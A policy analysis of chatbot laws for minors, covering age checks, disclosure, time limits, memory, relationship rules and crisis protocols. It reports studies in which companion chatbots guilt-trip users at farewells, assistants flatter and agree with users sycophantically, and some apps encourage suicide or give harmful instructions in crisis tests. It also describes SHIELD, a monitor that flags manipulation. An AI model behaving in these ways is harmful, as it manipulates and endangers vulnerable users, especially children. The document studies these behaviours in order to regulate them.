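Suppose a chatbot has one million users, 10 percent of them minors, and a method of identifying minors that is right 95 percent of the time for both minors and adults. It correctly identifies 95,000 of the 100,000 minors and misses 5,000. It also wrongly restricts 5 percent of the 900,000 adults, or 45,000 people, so nearly a third of the users it restricts are adults.

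The operator can change this balance by moving the threshold. The accuracy figures in the first and third rows below are assumptions chosen to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: right for 85% of minors and 99% of adults | 85,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Middle: right for 95% of both | 95,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Strict: right for 99% of minors and 85% of adults | 99,000 | 1,000 | 135,000 |

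Moving from the lenient to the middle setting restricts 3.6 more adults for each additional minor caught, compared with 22.5 when moving from the middle to the strict setting. A law that requires a method to be "95 percent accurate" without specifying for which users would leave the choice of setting to the operator.

The results also depend on the share of users who are minors. If only 1 percent of the million were minors, as might happen with an assistant sold mainly for office work, the middle setting would restrict 9,500 minors and 49,500 adults. More than four in five restricted users would then be adults, even though the method was no less accurate.

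A second check can correct many of these mistakes. If four-fifths of the 45,000 adults proved their age, 9,000 would remain restricted. Operators can also send only doubtful cases to the second check. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested this with 283,515 images, treating estimates within a margin on either side of an age threshold as doubtful. The software classified the clear cases, 91 to 99 percent of the total, and left the rest for document checks. A chatbot popular with people aged 15 to 25 would have more of its users near the threshold than a national identity system does, so it would probably need to send a larger share to the second check.

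The right threshold also depends on what happens to users who are misclassified. Treating a minor as an adult is serious if the adult version allows sexual roleplay, but treating an adult as a minor also matters if the children's version cuts users off after two hours. Giving everyone basic protections, such as a crisis protocol, reduces the danger to minors who are missed and doesn't require an age check.

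### What happened where checks became compulsory

No country has yet measured a compulsory age check on chatbots at scale. The nearest evidence comes from adult sites and social media.

Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. Lueks and colleagues explain that face estimation, credit card checks and digital identity services can meet this standard, but a user's own statement of age does not. In August 2025 The Washington Post reviewed 90 of the largest adult sites in Britain and found 14 without checks. All 14 had gained British visitors, and one had about twice as many as a year earlier.

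Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another place and can make a British visitor appear to be abroad, also rose. Ofcom's *Online Nation* report for 2025 put daily VPN users at about 650,000 before the checks, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and about 900,000 in November, which suggests that much of the first surge was temporary. These counts have no comparison group and do not separate children from adults who wanted to avoid showing identification.

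The best-designed study concerns American state laws on adult sites. David Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in states that had passed such laws with a weighted combination of states that had not, chosen to match earlier trends. They registered their analysis plan in advance. Three months after the laws took effect:

- searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent;
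- searches for a large site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 percent;
- searches for VPNs had risen by 23.6 percent.

This is good evidence of displacement, although searches are a rough guide to visits and the searchers' ages are unknown. Part of the 51 percent fall occurred because Pornhub blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages. The study therefore measures what happens when a law makes a popular site hard to reach, whether or not the age checks work.

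Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. The following month its online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This is strong evidence that companies acted, but Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so the total must include several accounts for many children. The total also does not measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age or moved to services outside the ban.

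Chatbot laws may cause less evasion than these rules because most of them let minors keep using the product in a safer form. A teenager moved to ChatGPT's teen version keeps the account and can still get help with homework. Teenagers have more reason to leave when a company excludes them, as Character.AI did in November 2025 when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. They can also easily find and install a small companion app with no age checks. A law could leave teenagers worse off if it drives them from a large product with a crisis protocol to an app without one. Regulators could watch for this by surveying teenagers about every chatbot they use, before and after the law takes effect, instead of counting accounts at the companies that comply.

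VPNs also make state laws harder to apply. New York's law covers users who are physically in the state, so it still protects a teenager in Brooklyn whose VPN makes her appear to be in Ohio. But an operator that doesn't apply New York's rules everywhere may not know to apply them to her.

### The privacy objection and the replies

An age check meant to find children usually has to check adults too. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts, and many would say less if the operator also held their passport. Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal an age decision. Opponents also challenge age checks on free-speech grounds.

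Surveys collected by Lueks and colleagues show that people are more willing to support age checks than to undergo them. In one US poll, about 71 percent of adults favoured age verification for social media accounts. In another, two-thirds were uncomfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company, and 70 percent would not provide their child's. In Australia, about two-thirds were comfortable proving their age with an official ID card, but only 38 percent with a face scan or voice recording. Lueks and colleagues caution that such answers may not predict what people do when a website asks them to prove their age.

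One reply is that an age check need not identify anyone. Hanaoka and colleagues note that age estimation can work without storing a photo or any biometric data derived from it. *Position* (2026) argues that age estimation models do not process biometric data at all. It compares them with the standards for systems that recognise individuals, which limit how often a system may wrongly match two different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. It reasons that an age model should not count as an identification system if it cannot tell people apart.

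Lueks and colleagues disagree that face estimation is privacy-friendly. Users still send a photo of their face to a company that usually did not already have one, and outsiders usually cannot verify the software or the audits meant to prevent leaks. Their argument is the stronger one for a lawmaker, because even if the model cannot recognise a person, someone who obtains the selfie can run it through facial recognition software. Estimating age on the user's own device would reduce that risk if the photo never leaves it.

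Another reply is to separate the company that sees the document from the one that runs the chatbot. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or ID that a user sends to Persona, only a date of birth or an age prediction, and that Persona deletes the material within seven days. New York's law requires deletion immediately after the attempt to determine age, unless other laws require retention, and forbids using the material for any other purpose. A seven-day period would probably be too long there.

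A digital token can reveal even less about a user. A trusted body checks the person's age once and issues a cryptographic proof that the holder is an adult, without including a name or birth date. In one Australian study that Lueks and colleagues cite, people of all ages said they were most comfortable with tokens. Tokens still depend on that initial age check, and an adult can lend one to a child.

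Predicting age from behaviour spares most users from showing documents, but it requires ongoing analysis of how they use the chatbot and what they talk about. Where the option is available, an adult who objects to this can verify their age once by showing Persona their face or a document, after which OpenAI stops predicting it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, as Lueks and colleagues describe them, set five criteria for methods of checking age: accuracy, reliability, resistance to circumvention, intrusiveness and fairness between groups. Where several methods are about equally effective, the platform must choose the least intrusive. For a chatbot, that favours using a device signal or an age estimate first and asking for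 documents only when the result is doubtful or an adult disputes it.

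## Setting rules for disclosure, time limits, memory and emotional manipulation

After an operator identifies which users are minors, it must decide how its chatbot may treat them in everyday use. Laws now regulate how often a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, how long a child may use it, what it may remember, and how much it may act like a friend or lover. The evidence for these rules is uneven, and some of the best studies come from gambling, video games and social media.

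### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

New York's 2025 companion law requires a notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in a long session, as Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets the same interval, but only for users the operator knows are minors, and the notice must also remind them to take a break.

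Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest. The duty does not include later reminders, and it does not apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person.

Adam's Law replaces California's three-hour rule with a notice, in language suited to a child, that the operator must repeat "periodically" in long interactions. It doesn't set an interval, but three hours would make little sense because the law's default settings end a child's session after one hour.

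A notice changes behaviour when people would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80 percent.

Most people who use a companion app already know that it is software. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes a post by a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI" and worried about what would happen to the chatbot if he could no longer talk to it. In an experiment reported in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (Ho, Hancock and Miner, 2018), 98 people talked about their feelings to a partner described as either a chatbot or a person. A human wrote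 the replies in both cases, and participants benefited about equally whichever they believed they were talking to.

A reminder might still help by interrupting a long session. The closest large test comes from online gambling. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) covered 1.6 million sessions on a site that showed a message after 1,000 consecutive spins. A plain message led only 0.67 percent of gamblers to stop, and one with feedback about their play led 1.39 percent to stop. Chatbot users may respond differently, but a line of text seems unlikely to work much better on someone absorbed in a conversation.

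Reminders may also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use companion chatbots, argue that telling an isolated person that their only confidant isn't human could deepen their distress. They rely mainly on users' accounts, so how often this happens is unknown. But the concern is reasonable, and a notice on a fixed schedule can appear at the worst moment in a conversation. California's term "periodically" lets an operator delay the notice while a child is upset, while New York's three-hour maximum gives an operator less room.

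A notice at the start of a conversation takes almost no effort to provide and protects anyone who is deceived. The case for repeating it every few hours is much weaker, and a legislature should not count on reminders to prevent dependence.

### Limits on time

Adam's Law requires a child's account to stop by default after one hour of continuous use and after two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and if no parent's account is linked to the child's, no one can, according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy.

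The law does not define how long a break must last before a new session starts, so an operator could restart the hour after a short one. The daily limit covers all the companion chatbots "under the operator's control", so a child with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours a day.

Time limits could help by leaving more time for sleep and friends, and by ending long conversations before the effects of safety training weaken. In the best-known trial on heavy use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and kinds of conversation for four weeks. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The assigned version and topic mattered much less.

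That result is weaker support for a time limit than it appears. The researchers randomised the version and the topic but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. The trial also cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because every participant had one.

Other experiments found short-term benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use. These results could be consistent with the earlier findings if a companion comforts people in the evening but replaces their friends over several months.

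The randomised evidence on time limits comes from social media. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Hunt, Marx and colleagues randomly assigned some of 143 university students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks, these students were less lonely and less depressed than those who carried on as usual. However, the students had volunteered for the study, so the result may not hold when a limit is imposed, as it is on a 14-year-old whose app locks at eight o'clock.

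In November 2019 China imposed a nationwide limit on online gaming for under-18s of 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no fall in heavy play. After the limits began, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week, an increase below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

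This is a warning about enforcement, but it does not prove the limits failed with children. The data did not include players' ages, so the much larger number of adults could hide a drop in minors' play. Children could also borrow an adult's account, which would make their play look like an adult's.

A time limit that a child can dismiss does very little to reduce use. TikTok introduced a 60-minute prompt for teenagers, who could enter a passcode and keep watching. Internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, reported by NPR in 2024, show that average use in the company's test fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. Adam's Law avoids this weakness by giving parents control of the limit.

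*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Californian lawmakers that chatbots differ from social media because they have no endless scroll and because most teenagers use ChatGPT for specific projects. The argument has some merit. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, time spent revising chemistry counts towards the same two-hour limit as time spent confiding in it, and a pupil without a linked parent who reaches the limit while revising would be locked out for the evening. An operator could offer a separate homework tool that does not meet the definition of a companion, but it would have to remove most of what makes a general assistant pleasant to use. The legislature could instead have limited only open-ended social conversation, but operators would then have to classify what children talk about.

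### Memory and notifications

Memory lets a chatbot follow up on events in a user's life, such as an exam, but it also gives the chatbot more of the user's opinions to agree with. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how models answered with and without two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. A stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in agreement. The sample is small, but the result gives a specific reason to restrict memory, beyond the general worry about attachment.

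Adam's Law requires "persistent conversational memory" to be off by default for children, so the chatbot may not draw on old conversations in new ones. The definition excludes information needed for the child's safety, for identifying the user, or for settings and preferences. The rule is looser for children aged 16 and 17, who can reopen an old conversation if the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to let an operator leave memory on by default for them if the operator has effective controls to keep its safety measures from weakening.

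New York's rule is shorter and stricter. The New York State Senate text bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier "or in any previous user session". It has no exception for safety. Read literally, it forbids a chatbot to consider a peanut allergy that a girl mentioned on Monday when she asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday. The problem is more serious if she said on Monday that she wanted to hurt herself. California's exception is the better drafting, and New York's attorney general could try to address the problem in rules.

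Turning memory off does not delete anything. The June 2026 version of Adam's Law would have put children's accounts in an "ephemeral mode" by default, with conversations permanently deleted within 48 hours, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law dropped this requirement. It restricts how operators may use and share children's data but allows them to keep the transcripts, and requires them to do so in cases of serious self-harm.

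*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each rated four of nine privacy controls, which included a switch for memory. Controls that let people delete what they had said did most to increase their willingness to confide in a chatbot, although many doubted that deletion would really remove everything. The adults were rating imaginary products, so their answers show what they want rather than what they would do. Such controls could also carry a risk for children, since a child who feels safer may reveal more to a product that she already relies on too much.

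Adam's Law also requires push notifications to be off by default, whereas the June version would have blocked them only during set hours. A companion that sends "I've been thinking about you" at bedtime can restart a conversation the child had ended, and a time limit alone would not prevent this if the child had minutes left. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) studied notifications in general. It found that among 237 people, receiving them in three daily batches improved mood and attention, while receiving none made people more anxious about missing something. Silencing a single app is a much smaller change and probably carries less of that risk.

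### How many parents use the controls

Few parents use supervision tools on the platforms that have published figures. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used its tools. Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, or roughly one supervising parent for every hundred teenagers. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022.

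A law that only offers parental controls and relies on parents to use them would therefore protect few children. Adam's Law makes the strict settings the default and lets parents loosen them, so children whose parents do nothing keep the protections. This is probably the best idea in the statute's design rules. The law also requires operators to promote the controls to parents and, every two years from 2028, to test whether parents and children can find and use them.

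The burden falls on teenagers who cannot get a parent to link an account. If chatbots follow Snapchat's pattern, almost every 17-year-old in California will have a two-hour limit that nobody can lift. Some will have absent or hostile parents, but many more will have parents who never got round to linking an account. All of them will have a reason to pass as adults, which puts more strain on the age checks. A legislature could reduce that incentive by letting older teenagers change some settings themselves, as Adam's Law already does in part for memory.

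### Advertising

People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, which makes the conversations valuable to advertisers. Adam's Law bars operators from using personal information from the chat to target ads at a child, from showing ads based on the child's activity on other services, and from selling the child's data. Operators may still show labelled ads based on the child's age, approximate location, device or interest in a product during that session.

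An operator can show a boy an ad for running shoes if he asks about them, but it should not show him one for diet pills if he says he hates how he looks. The boundary is less clear when he says both in the same message, because one sentence can be both an "expressed interest in goods or services" and personal information. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it said it would not show them to users it believed to be under 18. Other operators could avoid this difficulty by adopting the same policy.

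The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship.

### Rules on relationships

Both states regulate how a chatbot presents itself to a child, and New York goes further on most points. The table compares the wording of the two laws.

| Behaviour towards a minor | Adam's Law | New York's S9051B |
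|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or to have emotions | Covered | Covered, even when playing a human character |
| Romance | Covers expressed or simulated romantic interest | Covers any implied personal relationship |
| Friendship | Covers claims of special understanding and encouraging emotional reliance | Covers any implied personal relationship |
| Praise | Covers excessive praise out of proportion to the context | Covers all flattery and sycophancy |
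| Personal opinions | Not covered | Covered |
| Unprompted questions about feelings | Not covered | Covered |
| Discouraging breaks | Covered | Covered only if it is an emotional appeal or encourages isolation |
| Asking for purchases to keep the relationship | Covered | Not named |

New York's remaining bans cover reusing old personal information, deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is a machine, promoting self-harm or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails, and sexual content. The eighth item on the list lets the attorney general issue regulations banning other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

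The law's wording on human characters covers some harmless uses. A pupil who asks a chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson, or a Parisian waiter for French practice, is asking it to suggest that it is a human character. The law has no exception for role-play that the child requests. California's ban on "claiming" to be human leaves more room to argue that such role-play is not a claim.

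Unusually direct evidence supports the rule against discouraging breaks. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly 40 percent, the chatbot responded by appealing to guilt, acting needy, hinting that the user was about to miss something, or using a similar tactic. One app, designed for well-being, never did this.

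The researchers then reproduced these replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Compared with a neutral reply, manipulative farewells increased how much people did after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. The tactic also made people more inclined to quit the app, a commercial cost that a company tracking only daily usage might miss.

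The participants were adults in brief conversations, and nobody has shown that children respond the same way. Still, the behaviour is easy to recognise, serves no purpose for the user and was absent from one of the six apps, so an operator can hardly argue it is unavoidable. California's wording covers all of these tactics. New York's may not cover a chatbot that says it has a secret to share before the child leaves, because that relies on the child's curiosity and isn't obviously an emotional appeal.

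Proposals to stop chatbots from simulating friendship are more divisive than proposals to stop them from simulating romance. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a California teachers' union asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship with children", and two other groups wanted California to follow New York's bill. The committee suggested that the bill's author consider this. The final law bans simulated romance but not friendliness.

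Those who want the wider ban argue that the bond itself is harmful. Knox and colleagues propose several ways this could happen. A companion never moves away or grows up, so the relationship has no natural end, and some Replika users have described guilt about "abandoning" a chatbot by deleting it. Knox and colleagues present these as hypotheses to be tested. The case against the wider ban is that companions relieved loneliness in experiments, and that some children have nobody else to talk to. But the experiments studied adults over short periods, so they cannot show what a friendly chatbot does to a 12-year-old over two years. California's compromise is sensible while that remains unknown. It allows a chatbot to be kind to a child but forbids it to tell her that it understands her as nobody else does.

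### Judging excessive praise

The same praise, such as "You have a real gift for this", might be fair comment on one child's poem and flattery on another's. The June version of Adam's Law tried to solve this problem by defining a chatbot as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and excessively so if this was likely to impair the user's autonomy. To prove a violation, a prosecutor would have needed evidence about the company's purposes or the effect on usage.

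The enacted wording, praise "disproportionate to the context", is easier to apply because an investigator can judge it from a transcript, but it is also narrower. Researchers use "sycophancy" for agreement as well as compliments. If a chatbot endorsed a boy's belief that his classmates were plotting against him without praising him, the clause on praise would not cover it. New York's clause would, but it has no threshold, so one generous remark about a drawing could count as flattery.

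Inflated praise may harm the children it is meant to help. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *"That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!"*, had 240 children copy a painting and then sent each a note from a supposed professional painter. Some notes called the drawing beautiful, others called it "incredibly" beautiful, and others contained no praise. After receiving inflated praise, children with low self-esteem chose easier drawings to copy next, while those with high self-esteem chose harder ones. The right amount of praise therefore depends on the child's self-esteem, which an operator usually cannot observe.

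Consistency is easier to achieve by comparing answers than by judging them one at a time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave five AI assistants the same arguments to assess and varied only what the user said about them. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like an argument and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Since the arguments had not changed, the difference must have come from training that rewarded pleasing answers. A regulator could test praise in the same way. If a chatbot praises a story much more when a child says that she spent all week on it, the extra praise does not reflect the story's quality.

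This method does not determine how much praise is too much. To help set that limit, a regulator could ask several teachers to rate a sample of replies independently and publish how often they agreed. Operators would have fair warning about replies that most of the teachers considered excessive, but a penalty would be hard to justify where the teachers were divided.

Users' own ratings are a poor guide. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The company later explained that users in its trials had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the favourable numbers.

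### Software that watches for manipulation

An operator can instruct its chatbot not to manipulate children and also run a second model that checks each exchange and intervenes. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues built such a supervisor, SHIELD, in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025). SHIELD is an ordinary language model with written instructions to look for five problems: over-attachment, violations of consent or boundaries, abusive role-play, manipulation to prolong the conversation, and encouragement of isolation. If it finds one, it adds a warning.

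The researchers wrote 100 prompts, 90 about these problems and 10 about technical matters, and gave them to five chatbots. A psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of the 498 usable exchanges (12.9 percent) to be concerning. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 and missed the other 26, which were 5.2 percent of all usable exchanges. It also wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 acceptable replies.

These results show that a cheap monitor can catch a good share of subtle manipulation, including some that existing filters miss. Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for screening unsafe content, caught none of the concerning replies when the researchers used it as the monitor. But each test was a single question and answer, while dependence develops over weeks. The results also rest on one person's judgement of which replies were concerning.

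False alarms would also be a larger problem in ordinary use, where manipulative replies are probably rarer, because the researchers chose many of their prompts to provoke bad replies. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 replies to real children are manipulative. At the same error rates, SHIELD would catch 59 of them and wrongly flag about 500 good replies. About nine in ten warnings would be mistakes, and children would soon ignore them. An operator could reduce the damage by having the monitor quietly trigger a rewrite of the reply instead of a warning.

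The legal standard determines how much a monitor like this helps an operator. Under Adam's Law, running and improving one would be good evidence of "reasonable measures", even though it misses some replies. New York bans the features outright, so each of the 26 replies that SHIELD missed could be a violation if a minor in New York received it. That gives operators a strong reason to restrict chatbots heavily for minors, as the legislature may have intended.

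### A gap in California from January to June 2027

Replacing an old law with a better one can leave a period with neither. Adam's Law deletes three duties that SB 243 imposed when an operator knew that a user was a minor:

- to disclose that the user is talking to AI;
- to give the reminder at least every three hours;
- to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

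These duties appear to lapse on 1 January 2027, when Eichen and Leong say the whole law lapses, and most of their replacements start six months later. During those six months, California law will not entitle children to the reminder every three hours that adults will get under New York's 2025 law.

Another bill, SB 300, could have kept the old duties in place. As amended in January 2026, it retained all three and strengthened the last from a duty to take "reasonable measures" to a duty to prevent sexual material. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) reports that the Assembly moved the bill to the inactive file on 30 August 2026. The next day, the Assembly sent Adam's Law back to the Senate for its final vote.

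The practical effect may be small. California's protections for users of all ages stay in force, as do the general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, criminal law on child sexual abuse material, and ordinary negligence law. Large operators have already built the reminders and have little reason to remove them for half a year, particularly with New York's stricter law starting on 1 January. The risk comes from small companion apps that did the minimum under SB 243, and the loss of the sexual-content duty matters much more there than the loss of the reminders.

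California's legislature could still close the gap with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote. Drafters elsewhere can avoid the problem by adding one sentence that keeps the old duties in force until their replacements take effect.

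## Setting rules for users in crisis

All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require a crisis protocol, but legislatures have left much of its content to operators. A complete protocol would cover seven steps:

1. **Detection.** Software recognises that a user may be in danger.
2. **Reply.** The chatbot responds without encouraging the user or supplying dangerous information.
3. **Referral.** The chatbot names a helpline or another source of human help.
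4. **Refusal.** The chatbot follows a plan for users who decline the referral.
5. **Notice to a parent.** The operator alerts the family if the user is a minor.
6. **Human review.** A trained person reads the conversation and judges how serious it is.
7. **Referral to police.** The operator contacts the authorities when someone's life appears to be in immediate danger.

### What the laws require at each step

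The table compares California's SB 243, New York's 2025 companion law and Adam's Law, whose crisis rules start on 1 July 2027.

| Step | SB 243 (all users) | New York 2025 (all users) | Adam's Law (children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Implied, since a user's statement triggers the referral | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Implied; the operator also judges whether a threat is "credible and imminent" |
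| Reply | Protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Protocol to address what the user said | Protocol to reduce the risk of promoting suicide or self-harm |
| Referral | Notice naming crisis services | Notice naming crisis services | Timely support within the app and a clear referral |
| Refusal | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Parent | No rule | No rule | One of two options in an imminent crisis |
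| Human review | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Police | No rule | No rule | No rule |

The text of SB 243 that GovBuddy reproduces still includes the operator's duty to users in crisis, but the section sets no standard for how well the operator's protocol must work.

When an operator decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law also requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, or do both. The option to notify a parent doesn't apply if it would risk serious harm to the child. An operator could always choose the helpline and never warn a parent of the danger. It must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must also keep the relevant transcripts for at least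 three years.

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) covers users who threaten somebody else, which none of the three protocols does. Under its central duty, a service must "immediately interrupt its interaction" with a user of any age who expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or others, and direct the user to crisis services (Geist, *Everything All At Once*, 2026). Those services must be available immediately and let the user talk to a person. A chatbot therefore could not satisfy the bill with an automated reply alone, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

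### How chatbots behaved as a crisis deepened

Two studies from 2026 tested what products do in these conversations. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, compared companion apps with general assistants. They wrote two versions of each of six fictional users, who ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow. One version had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and the other had an explicit plan.

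A language model played these users in 20-turn conversations through the products' public interfaces. The researchers tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants, with ten conversations for each combination of product, user and stage, for a total of 960. A second model, GPT-5.4, then labelled every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating hopeless beliefs, discouraging human contact or helping the user move closer to acting.

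| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% |

Even the two safest products behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations. The companion apps also made crisis referrals far less often than the general assistants when users had thoughts but no plan (5.4 percent against 82.9 percent).

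The products diverged further once the user had a plan. GPT-5.5 improved, as its share of conversations in the table's category fell from 23.3 to 10.0 percent, while Grok's share rose from 65 to 100 percent. Replika averaged 18 harmful behaviours per conversation, up from 6. In 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations at this stage, the chatbot glorified suicide, encouraged progress towards it or gave harmful instructions.

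Better detection would not have prevented all of this harm. Grok recognised the risk in 85 percent of its conversations and still ranked among the most harmful products. If a law required only detection and a referral, a chatbot could comply and still make the user's crisis worse.

The gap between the safest and most harmful products is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages should be treated with caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but that review did not check the model's labels against a clinician's. OpenAI made both the labelling model and one of the tested products. The model may also have been more sensitive to the explicit language of the planning stage. The fictional users spoke like people in Singapore, sometimes in Singlish, the local form of English. The test was set in Singapore, where an operator may apply different rules, so the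 low referral rate doesn't prove that Replika or Character.AI broke California's law.

### What chatbots do after a refusal

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested the step that all three laws leave out. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general models from eight companies. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, then declined referrals until the chatbot stopped making them or the user had declined ten. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

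In 99.7 percent of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, and it nearly always named a specific service. The models differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. Eight of the 17 models stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

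Models that stopped sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. If the user is a child in California, that could conflict with the duty in Adam's Law to take reasonable measures against "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". The newer version persisted less than the older one in all five pairs that the researchers could compare, so an operator can't assume that an update preserves its protocol.

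Repeating a referral does not by itself amount to good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked whether the user was safe in only 0.7 percent of replies once the subject had changed. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Anthropic's models look safest in the Singaporean test and among the weakest on persistence because the tests measured different things. Liao and colleagues did not count failing to repeat a referral as a harmful behaviour.

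The study's large limitation for lawmakers is that Nepal and colleagues accessed the models through a developer interface, without the hidden instructions and extra safety software that a consumer app may add. They also tested no companion apps. Their scripted user had no age or history and refused to call in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain why she doesn't want to.

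### Whether people follow referrals

A referral helps only if the person acts on it, and many people don't. Nepal and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line while searching online about suicide called it. People with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

In the most relevant experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform for Increasing the Use of Crisis Services*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts suggested a crisis. Only about 22 percent said they were very likely to use the services the app offered. Common reasons for reluctance were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. The researchers randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange about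 such obstacles. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, use of crisis services was 23 percent higher in this group than in the control group. Fewer than half answered the survey, and use was self-reported, so the true effect could be smaller.

Chatbots almost never ask users what is stopping them from seeking help. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, only 2 percent of replies that urged a user to seek help after a refusal asked this question. Adding it would be an easy improvement to test, and a chatbot is better suited to asking it than a static message is.

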